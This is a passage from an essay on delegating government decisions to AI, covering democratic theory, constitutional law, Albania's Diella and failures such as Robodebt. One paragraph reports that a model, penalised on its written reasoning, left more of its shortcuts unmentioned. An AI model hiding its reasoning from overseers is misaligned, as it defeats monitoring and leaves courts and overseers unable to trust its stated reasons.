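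AI's superiority might also be much harder to dispute than a professor's. No reasonable chess player thinks he can beat the best programs, because anybody can play them and lose. If an AI system had forecast floods better than every rival for twenty years, it would be unreasonable to reject its forecasts, and Estlund's requirement might allow a government to rely on them. But no score can show that people are wrong to doubt an AI's judgement about how much a village is worth. So the answer works for forecasts, where few people object to delegation anyway, but not for the aims that Alexander's fifth arrangement would hand over.

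A defender of AI rule could draw an answer from Estlund's own theory, which holds that people can come under an authority they never accepted if it would have been wrong to refuse it. For example, if a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash, the passenger has a duty to do so even if he doesn't agree to take orders. The defender could say that refusing to be ruled by a fully aligned and vastly wiser AI would be just as wrong, particularly if people would die as a result.

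The example supports temporary delegation in an emergency, but not much more. The flight attendant gains authority only over the rescue, and the passenger can see for himself that people are bleeding. An AI that governed permanently would need authority over matters where people disagree about the harm of refusing to obey. Estlund's requirement exists to protect the people who have to obey, and they are human whether a person or an AI governs them. This answers a point Volkov might add, that standards developed for human rulers apply less strongly to algorithms.

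### Good results by what measure

Even if people set Estlund's objection aside and agree to accept whichever government produces the best results, they still have to decide which results are best, and they can't learn that from even a perfect forecast.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two flood schemes. The first protects 10,000 homes in a prosperous city, worth 5 billion euros altogether. The second protects 20,000 homes in poorer towns, worth 2 billion. An AI system correctly predicts every flood for the next century. The first scheme produces better results if they are measured by the property damage prevented, and the second does if they are measured by the number of households kept dry. The residents of the towns won't agree that the first scheme produces better results, even though they understand the forecast.

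The same problem arises, less visibly, in decisions about the future. Economists usually reduce the value of a future loss by a fixed percentage a year, called the discount rate. A flood that will do 1 billion euros of damage in a hundred years counts as a loss of about 370 million today at a rate of 1 percent, but only about 20 million at 4 percent. A flood wall costing 100 million is therefore well worth building at the lower rate but not at the higher one. The choice of rate depends partly on how rich people will be in a hundred years, which an AI system could try to forecast. It also depends on how much the living owe to people who aren't born yet, which is a moral question, and also a political one when taxes pay for the wall.

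This also shows where the comparison between the state and a train operator fails. Passengers mostly want the same things from a train, and those who don't like it can often drive, whereas citizens want incompatible things from the same state and all have to live with what it does. The state therefore can't give everyone what they ask for, as a service provider is supposed to, and most of politics is deciding between conflicting demands.

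Defenders can fairly reply that many results aren't controversial. Almost everybody would prefer fewer deaths from floods at the same cost, and governments fail at plenty of things that nobody opposes. If an AI system could find improvements that made some people better off and nobody worse off, the dispute about measures wouldn't arise. This is the strongest part of the argument from results, and it justifies giving AI a lot of work. But few large policies leave nobody worse off. Even when a government chooses a cheaper flood wall, the firm that would have built the expensive one loses a contract, and somebody must decide how to share out the money saved.

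Alexander answers, or could answer, that a godlike AI would know the right measure as well as the right forecast. That may be right, but the towns would then have to accept that their homes should flood because the AI had weighed their claims correctly, which raises Estlund's question again.

### Asking the people without an election

Another reply is that the system could find out what citizens want and do that, instead of relying on its own idea of a good result. This is a separate argument for delegation because it appeals to the people's will rather than the AI's wisdom, and at first sight it seems more democratic. It rests on a criticism of elections, which are a crude way to learn what citizens want. A voter chooses once every few years between a handful of parties, each with a programme covering hundreds of subjects, and her ballot doesn't show whether she wanted her party's flood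 wall or only its tax cut.

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed that every citizen might have a software agent that learns her views and votes on bills for her. He later tested part of the idea with Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi, using Brazilians' opinions on proposals from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of the answers predicted a person's other answers better than a simple rule that she agrees with everything her side proposes, so the models picked up views that party affiliation alone would not predict. But predicting opinions on published proposals is much easier than predicting opinions on proposals nobody has made yet.

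Even perfect knowledge of everyone's views might not reveal what the people want. Suppose 100 voters in a coastal town must choose between building a sea wall, moving the town inland and buying insurance:

- 40 prefer the wall, then moving, then insurance.
- 35 prefer moving, then insurance, then the wall.
- 25 prefer insurance, then the wall, then moving.

A majority prefers the wall to moving (65 to 35), moving to insurance (75 to 25), and insurance to the wall (60 to 40), so whatever the town does, a majority would rather do something else. If the option with the most first choices wins, the town builds the wall. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, the town moves, by 110 points to 105. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Elections have the same problem, but an election only has to apply a rule that people adopted beforehand.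 Any claim that a system has discovered the people's will is false in this town, because there is no such will to discover.

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, argues that no one has a single will to outsource, because every individual and every group is a coalition of wills competing for control. He adds that ending this conflict for good would mean that some wills had permanently lost. His claim that no one has a single will is too strong for some questions, since hardly anyone has mixed feelings about wanting a dry house. It is more convincing for choices between aims. A voter may want both lower taxes and better schools and not know which she wants more until she has to choose.

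A system that replaced voting would also need information about each citizen's political views, which the secret ballot keeps private. Zhou reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can often identify him as the author of a conversation from ten or twelve messages. A model that can infer this much from a few messages might predict votes well, but whoever controlled it would also have a list of the government's opponents.

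Defenders could meet some of these objections by showing every citizen her predicted vote and letting her change it. She could then correct the system's mistakes, and the decision would rest on a vote she had at least been free to change. But this is still voting, on a form the software has already filled in. If most people left the form alone, the software's predictions would in practice determine the result, much as a model's recommendations decide cases when a caseworker never overrules them. The proposal supports using AI to help people vote more often and on more subjects, but not making decisions without asking them.

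### Wants that politics helps to form

Both arguments for delegation rest on the assumption that citizens' wants exist before politics begins. Yet people often find out what they want by arguing about it. A resident who has never thought about moving the town may reject the idea, then change his mind after hearing a neighbour describe being flooded for the third time. A model that recorded his view before that conversation would have been accurate then, but out of date a day later.

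In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined an all-wise despot who governed well, and asked what sort of people would develop under such a ruler. He thought people with no say in public affairs would stop thinking about them. In making this objection, Mill accepted that governments should be judged by results, and he counted citizens' own abilities among those results.

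A defender of delegation can answer that most voters already spend little time on politics, and that people can develop their judgement at work, in families and in clubs. Mill may well have exaggerated how much voting every few years develops people's minds. His argument is stronger against delegating all public decisions than against delegating flood policy, because people who still decided other public questions would keep some practice in doing so.

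An AI government would also influence the preferences by which people judged it. It would run the schools, decide where towns grew and perhaps answer most people's questions about public affairs. If its task were to satisfy people's preferences, it could succeed by changing them to match what it already provided, as well as by giving people what they want. Zhou complains that the talks, emails and videos he comes across increasingly share one AI-written voice. That is one writer's impression, but if the model that measured citizens' opinions also helped form them, it would partly be measuring its own influence.

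Human governments also shape opinion, often less scrupulously than an aligned AI would, and defenders of delegation can reasonably say that such an AI would refuse to manipulate people. But any government influences what its citizens want, even without manipulating them. Building a road, for example, leads some people to take up driving. In a democracy, opposition parties have a reason to tell voters that they have settled for too little. If an AI had full discretion, people who wanted to know whether its results were good would need to ask somebody independent of it.

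## Whether AI differs from the unelected officials democracies already use

Most of the people who exercise public power in a democracy never stood for election. If an AI system is just another unelected official, a country that accepts judges and central bankers has no objection in principle to using one, though it may still question the terms. If AI differs from these officials in a way that affects citizens' control, accepting them doesn't justify accepting AI. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a handbook, summarises a chapter by Bertsou and colleagues, who think that human experts and AI both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but that AI can make those decisions harder to understand and challenge.

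The human officials also differ a great deal from one another.

| Question | Civil servant | Judge | Central bank | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The agency, under rules parliament made | The government, parliament or a commission | The government or parliament chooses governors for fixed terms | An agency buys or builds it, and often a company designs it |
| What mandate binds it? | Statutes, regulations and superiors' instructions | The constitution, statutes and often precedent | A statute or treaty, usually with a goal such as stable prices | The law binds the agency; training and instructions shape the model |
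| Must it give reasons? | Usually, to the person affected | Yes, in public | It explains its policy in general, but not to each borrower | Only if the law requires the agency to provide them |
| Can anyone punish or remove it? | Yes | Only for serious misconduct or incapacity | Governors, on similar grounds | People can switch it off or retrain it, but not punish it |
| Does it live under its decisions? | Usually | Usually | Its governors pay the same prices as everyone else | No |

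### Which differences are permanent

How an AI system is appointed, what its mandate is and what reasons it gives mostly reflect how governments now buy software. A parliament could hold hearings on a particular version of a model, approve it by statute and write its instructions into the act. In one respect it could vet a model more thoroughly than a judicial nominee, by testing it on ten thousand practice cases. But an updated model may behave differently, while a judge stays roughly the same person after her appointment. Parliament would therefore have to approve every update or let somebody else decide which ones needed its approval.

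Software is legally easier to remove than an official, since an agency can switch off a model without proving misconduct. This is useful when the system does a clerk's work but dangerous when it does a judge's. Judges have secure posts so that they can rule against the government, and a minister who could retrain an AI judge could make it rule in the government's favour. Protecting the AI judge from ministers would make it harder for elected people to change, which is much of what worries critics about AI in government. Defenders of delegation therefore can't cite both civil servants and judges as precedents for the same system, because civil servants work under a minister's control and judges work outside it.

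Nobody can punish an AI model. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people can hold elected officials, judges and soldiers accountable for misapplying a principle because they are moral agents, to whom the principle is supposed to mean something. This contrast is a little weaker for judges and central bankers, since the law deliberately protects them from punishment for decisions that merely turn out badly. Punishment deters misconduct, and testing and retraining a model can serve the same purpose, perhaps better. But punishment also lets the people wronged by a decision see somebody answer for it, which retraining doesn't.

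An AI system doesn't live under its decisions, as it will never claim disability benefit or pay a mortgage. Democracies sometimes accept human officials who don't live under theirs. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which sits in London, is still the highest court for several Caribbean countries. But Barbados and Belize have moved their final appeals to a Caribbean court, partly because they thought the region should have its own judges. People seem to care whether officials live among those they govern, but don't always require it.

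Software can also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Suppose a minister wants the benefits agency to turn down claims from a district that voted against her. She would need hundreds of human caseworkers to comply, and any of them might refuse or call a journalist. If a model handled the claims, she would need only the few people who can edit its instructions. Engineers could train the model to refuse unlawful orders, but its developers would then largely decide which orders it treated as unlawful. This difference is not inevitable, because an agency could run several models from different developers and require many officials to approve a change. However, agencies that automate to save money have little incentive to take these precautions.

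*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) avoids the comparison by denying that an AI system is any kind of official. It describes a bureaucracy as a chain of responsibility between people, which in a democracy starts with elected representatives. It treats AI as an artefact within that chain, much like an office procedure, with no moral status of its own. This account is sensible for routine administration, where somebody in the chain can read the procedure and change it, but it fits badly when the system's choices are the policy and people only pass them on.

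### What constitutional law requires

Under German constitutional law, an exercise of public power should ideally rest on a decision of the legislature and come from an official whose appointment can be traced back to parliament (Engel 2026, *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). The state may interfere with freedom or property only if parliament has explicitly granted that power in a statute.

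The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 July 2019* (2019) sets out the doctrine in detail. The case concerned the supervision and winding-up of banks in the European Union, work done partly by independent bodies. The court rejected the complaints, but held that every act of public authority in Germany must be traceable to the citizens. Officials have personal legitimation if the people or parliament elected them, or if someone who has such legitimation appointed them. Their decisions have substantive legitimation because the law binds the officials and higher authorities oversee and instruct them.

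A model can meet the substantive half of this standard, since statutes and instructions can govern what it does. It can't hold an appointment, so an official who adopts its output has to provide the personal link. A weak personal link may still be acceptable, because the court, which can strike down laws, considers whether the overall level of legitimation is sufficient and lets judicial review or special parliamentary oversight compensate for lost influence. It also requires a justification for every reduction and a certain level of legitimation in all cases. This position is close to rebalancing with a floor.

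The court accepts the European Central Bank's independence because German experience and scientific research suggest that an independent bank protects the currency better than one that needs politicians' short-term approval. Expertise alone would not justify that independence. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted to free an AI system from ministers' instructions would have to show that ministers do harm when they interfere in that field. Faster processing of disability claims wouldn't show this, because a model can process claims just as quickly under a minister's instructions.

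The court also holds that some tasks are so politically significant that the government must remain responsible for them, though it identifies these tasks only case by case. The constitution forbids subjecting citizens to an authority that they can neither escape nor, in principle, influence on free and equal terms. According to the court, no constitutional amendment can remove this core of democracy. The judges were writing about the European Union and have not ruled on government by AI, but permanently handing power to an AI would fit their description well. Germany would probably need a new constitution before it could agree to do so.

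For individual decisions, an ordinary German statute sets a stricter limit. The Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated official decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. Under this rule, a test like Australia's "substantially reduced functional capacity" would require a person's involvement because applying it takes judgement. EU law places a comparable limit on the Union's own agencies. Under the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 case, the Union may give them clearly defined executive powers, but not discretion so wide that it amounts to a transfer of responsibility.

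In American constitutional law, the limits on delegation depend more on the instruction Congress gives. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may give an agency power only with an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Courts also expect Congress to give an agency very clear authority before it decides a matter of great significance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests similar limits on delegating the governance of AI to AI systems. For example, an AI could propose how dangerous a model must be before a company has to evaluate it thoroughly, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal.

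These limits are weaker than they sound. The Supreme Court struck down delegations in 1935 because they lacked an intelligible principle, but it has since accepted guidance as loose as "the public interest". The major questions doctrine allows Congress to delegate broad power as long as it does so clearly. A statute that expressly directed an AI system to set energy prices in the public interest might therefore satisfy both doctrines. It would be more likely to fail under the constitution's rules on appointing officers, which the Court applies to those who exercise significant authority under federal law and which assume that an officer is a person.

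American courts are stricter about reasons. They check whether an agency considered the evidence, even where they can't judge whether its decision was correct, and they hold it to the reasons it acted on, not better ones it thought of afterwards. Caputo thinks that studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its reasoning could one day give courts a fuller guarantee than human agencies provide. However, in the small training run described in Google's 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, a penalty that reached the model's written reasoning led it to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned. A court therefore couldn't safely treat a model's written reasoning as its true reasons.

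### Decisions that no person makes

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests. Governments mostly need the last exception, which requires a law with safeguards. Finland has passed such a law, which is why its benefits agency, Kela, can award child benefit with no human input.

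The word "solely" could let an agency avoid the rule by paying somebody to click "approve". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA declined to explain fully how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA said that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, wouldn't have made a decision. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or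 regulator assess that claim.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, advice can legally count as a decision. If a caseworker almost always follows the disability model's score, the agency can't avoid Article 22 just because her name is on the letter. However, the ruling was about loans, and its phrase "draws strongly" is vague. A caseworker who departs from the score in one file out of a hundred surely draws strongly on it, but it is less clear whether a court would say the same of one who departs from it in one file out of five.

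Article 22 also does not cover the decisions that trouble democratic theorists most, because it protects individuals only against decisions about them in particular. If an AI system chose how generous disability benefit should be, it would affect every claimant, but it would be making a general rule rather than deciding anyone's case. European data-protection law is therefore strictest about decisions in individual cases, where the argument from self-rule is weakest.

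The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The agency must choose overseers who have the competence, training and authority to do the job. The Act does not require a person to approve every decision, and overseers may still miss mistakes in practice. It also does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Kela's software probably falls outside it while remaining subject to Article 22.

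The oversight duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits assessment and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Parliament required a person to keep some control over the machine, but private bodies will have a large say in how much. Unver explains in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that developers who follow harmonised technical standards are presumed to comply with the Act. European standards organisations such as CEN and CENELEC write these standards, mostly with experts from industry, and civil society groups often lack the money to take part. Unver therefore thinks decisions about how far human oversight should go are largely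 made outside democratic forums.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has tested whether an AI system can hold an office, not just do some of its work. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a chatbot that helped people obtain documents from the government's website, as a member of his cabinet. Dawn (2025) reported that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, which Rama promised would become "100-percent corruption-free". The argument resembles the one for an independent central bank. If politicians and officials do harm by interfering in tenders, the state should take away their control over tenders.

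Diella, Albania's virtual minister, was not on the list of ministers that the president approved, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). A decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning". That kept a human answerable, but it also gave the head of government control of the system that was supposed to award the contracts. Using a program that can't take bribes doesn't prevent bribery of the people who configure it. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of AKSHI, the state agency that oversees Diella. Prosecutors were investigating alleged irregularities in tenders for digital infrastructure.

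Critics also objected that the constitution has no room for such a minister. DW reports that under Article 100 every member of the Council of Ministers must be a natural person, able to deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj said that a minister is accountable to citizens and that no algorithm can be. The government answered with a speech that the avatar delivered on parliament's screens. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes its claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". The government also used the speech to ask legislators to judge Diella by its function. That is a poor defence, because answering to parliament is part of a minister's function. If the speech had misled parliament, legislators would have had to question whoever wrote it.

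Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of two presidential decrees, and on 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority. In its statement, published in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court held that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. But it found no ground for reviewing the decrees, because they gave the prime minister a task without making general rules, the members had no standing to bring a dispute between state bodies, and there was no actual officeholder whose appointment the court could examine.

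The full reasons followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court called Diella a program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, used as a tool to process data in public procurement. It is neither a minister nor a ministry, so the constitution's rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

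The government therefore won because the majority found that Diella was not a minister. The majority was surely right about Diella's status, but its reasoning leaves a gap. A government could let a program make real decisions, call it a minister, and avoid review of the appointment because a program cannot be appointed. Only the court's principle that public powers can't pass to a tool would then protect citizens, and someone with standing would have to invoke it in a dispute about an actual decision, such as a tender.

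No such dispute has arisen, and there is no public evidence that Diella has decided a tender. In February 2026 Shehu still described it as a chatbot working within set limits. The government has since announced a larger role for it in a new procurement system, but promised in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that decision-making "will remain human". Diella is to assemble each company's file from more than 40 public registers. Rama also said it would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids.

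These stages can decide who wins a tender, because a specification that only one company can meet settles the outcome before any official opens a bid. Diella will be an adviser if officials can change what it proposes and do so when it is wrong. If they merely sign the result, Albania will have delegated procurement to software without the title or a statute that says so.

### When a company supplies the model

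GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption* reports that AKSHI built Diella on models from Microsoft and its Azure OpenAI service. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) saw an accountability problem in entrusting governing functions to technology that non-European companies may have developed. Governments have long bought equipment from private firms, but a model, unlike printed ballot papers, comes with dispositions that affect decisions.

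Engel describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues tested four language models on versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about sacrificing one person to save five. When saving the five meant pulling a lever, all four models chose to intervene more often than human participants did. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge or letting one patient die, Claude rarely chose to do so, while the other three often did. When the models were told which moral theory to follow, Gemini's answers changed readily, Llama's hardly changed, and Claude's were difficult to shift on utilitarian grounds.

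The experiment dates from 2025, and later versions of these models may answer differently. That is part of the problem for a government, because an agency that switched suppliers or accepted an update might change how it trades one group's interests against another's without anyone having proposed it. If the disability model refused 30 percent of 100,000 claims a year, and 33 percent after a routine update, 3,000 more people a year would go without the benefit, even though the act, the minister and the agency's instructions had not changed. Nobody in government would have chosen the higher refusal rate, and the company might not know that its update had caused it.

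Whether this delegates power to the company depends on who can change the system's behaviour and whether anyone else has to agree. The company is a supplier if the agency runs a fixed version, tests each update on old files and can refuse it. But if the company updates the model remotely, keeps secret how it was trained and decides what it may be used for, the company shares the power to decide, regardless of the contract's terms. Unver argues that technology companies and technical experts already hold this kind of governing authority, and that proprietary and contractual arrangements shield them from democratic accountability.

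The law allows some such arrangements. Engel notes that Germany lets private bodies exercise public power if there is an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. In a related case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private company calculates how much money a federal telephone and internet subsidy will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the figures to set the charge that telecoms firms pay. A lower court had objected that the Commission approved the figures more or less automatically, but the Supreme Court held that the company only advises and the Commission keeps the final say.

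By that standard, an agency with the legal right to reject a model's output has kept its power even if it never uses that right. The test in the SCHUFA ruling is instead how strongly the decision-maker relies on what the company supplies. That test is better for democratic purposes, because a right to reject the output is of little use to an agency that can't tell when an update has changed that output.

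## Whether compensating measures work in practice

Governments and companies have tried most of the measures meant to offset a loss of democratic control, some for long enough that there is evidence of whether they work.

### Review by a human official

Governments that put a person between a model and a decision hope to keep somebody answerable for the decision and to catch the model's mistakes. In 2022 Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that called for such oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't provide it. He also thought the policies did harm, because they made flawed algorithms look safe and shifted blame for mistakes onto frontline staff. He wanted agencies to show, before they used a system, that it suited the task and that their oversight plan worked in tests. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification.

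Officials differ widely in how often they overrule a model. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in less than 1 percent of cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges there overruled it in 18 percent of cases, rejecting about 12 percent of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

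It is hard to tell whether these overrides corrected mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, and lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, which shows how such people behave once released. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, with each judge's release rate unchanged.

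Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than chance. On average, the overrides raised the rate of misconduct among people released by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, but seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

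Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), who review the research on judges in *Man and Machine*, found little sign that judges simply do what the machine recommends, a common worry about officials who use AI. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, decisions followed the algorithm 70 percent of the time, and access to it made no significant difference to errors. But Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together* that the trial evaluated only one judge. In Kentucky, judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

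The economist Alex Albright found a larger effect that matters more for accountability. An algorithm's recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. She thinks this is partly because a judge who follows the algorithm has less to fear if the defendant reoffends. If so, the human in the loop still makes the decision but is less accountable for it.

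Findings also differ on whether reviewers catch a model's worst mistakes. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a glitch that gave staff at a child-abuse hotline some wrong risk scores, and found that the staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm intervened less often on its least accurate recommendations.

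The strongest evidence that human review can work comes from Grimon and Mills. In the American county they studied, teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could look up a score predicting whether the child would enter foster care within two years. In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

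The teams didn't achieve this by following the score, since they didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that having the score let them concentrate on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have done alone, though the trial didn't test the algorithm alone. The social workers also had the advantage of discussing each case as a group, while the bail judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing.

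Copying this arrangement for benefits need not be prohibitively expensive. Suppose a disability model proposes to refuse 30,000 of 100,000 claims a year. If a team of five spent twenty minutes on each proposed refusal, the reviews would take 50,000 staff hours, or the work of about thirty full-time staff. It would be harder to tell whether the reviews helped. When a defendant misses court, we learn that somebody made a bad prediction, but no later event reveals whether a woman with multiple sclerosis met the statutory test for benefits. To measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, an agency would have to give them some files with known mistakes and count how many they caught.

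### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was subject to an ombudsman, a tribunal and departmental lawyers, and it still ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In that time the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Justice Jonathan Beach (2026) gives these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and calls the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

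The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the program divided annual figures from the tax office by 26. Someone might be unemployed for the first half of a year, truthfully report no income while on benefits, and then earn A$26,000 in the second half. The program would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. She would then have to prove otherwise, possibly with payslips from several years earlier. If she couldn't, the department would demand repayment.

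Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might not comply with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In its report *Operation Myrtleford*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that one senior official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the ombudsman. The ombudsman had investigated in early 2017 and concluded in April that the scheme was operating lawfully. The commission called both officials' conduct corrupt but referred neither for prosecution, because their admissions to the commission could not be used in a criminal trial.

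Appeals helped few people beyond those who made them. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. Many similar rulings followed. Carney counted 220, according to the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), while a minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* cited the royal commission's figure of 424. Hearings at this level of the tribunal were private, and the government never appealed to a higher level, which would have made the rulings public. The royal commission, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

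Most of the damage came from the delay after early 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews of people's income before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore took place when the ombudsman was about to investigate or already had, and most of them after the tribunal had begun to rule against the scheme. The government gave up averaging only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful.

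Compensation took longer still. A court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. In June 2026, almost eleven years after the Robodebt scheme began, Beach replaced that settlement with one that includes A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, more than it had tried to collect.

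People chose the averaging, placed the burden of proof on benefit recipients and concealed the legal advice. The debts were unlawful because of this policy, and a clerk with a calculator could have produced any one of them. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the department had already used averaging before it fully automated the process to raise far more debts. Staff had looked into roughly 20,000 discrepancies a year, while the new system started about that many cases a week. Automation also removed staff who might have noticed the problem, and the royal commission, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, thought that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

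### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software caused less of the harm. The tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs, and parents pay part of the fee themselves. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the authority often reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share. A family that had received €10,000 and could document only €1,400 of a required €1,500 might have to return all €10,000. Officials treated many of these parents as fraudsters and refused to let them repay in instalments.

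By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each was entitled to at least €30,000, or more than €1.2 billion in total, before any assessment of their actual losses. Many were still waiting for that assessment. A parliamentary inquiry led by Chris van Dam had published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The inquiry blamed the tax authority, the ministers, the parliament that had passed such a harsh law, and the administrative courts. The government resigned a month later.

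Dutch parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. An appeal can't protect people from a bad rule if the judges believe they have to apply it. The national ombudsman did better than his Australian counterpart. In August 2017 he criticised the authority for stopping payments to 232 families who used the same childcare agency, and he recommended compensation, which the authority started to pay more than two years later. One of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, had already advised compensating these families in March 2017, but her managers set her advice aside.

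From 2013 the authority also used a machine-learning model to select applications for officials to check. The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one risk indicator, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), so they did not know what to look for when they checked it.

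Without the model, some parents, particularly foreign ones, would have been spared investigation. But officials pursued the 232 families because of their own suspicions about an agency, not because of the model, and the repayment rule would have been just as harsh if they had picked every file by hand. The scandal is therefore good evidence that reviewers need reasons, though it gives little support to the claim that automation caused most of the harm.

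In March 2017, somebody with legal training and official standing in each country saw that the government was acting wrongly. Nobody could make it stop, and the harm continued until the autumn of 2019.

### When appeals change the rule

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) tried to fix this with changes to the law. It recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings on social security, that agencies have systems for alerting senior officials to such rulings, and that public servants have a legal duty to assist the ombudsman. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. These changes would make a series of defeats harder to hide, but a department that lost the same argument 424 times still wouldn't be obliged to change its rule.

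A lawsuit in Idaho led to a change in the formula the state used to set support budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When the state introduced the formula, some people's budgets fell sharply, and officials told those who asked why that it was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of about 4,000 people, a judge ordered the state to reveal the formula, and experts found that it was based on unreliable data. In 2016 a federal court held that using the formula violated the constitutional right to due process and told the state to overhaul it.

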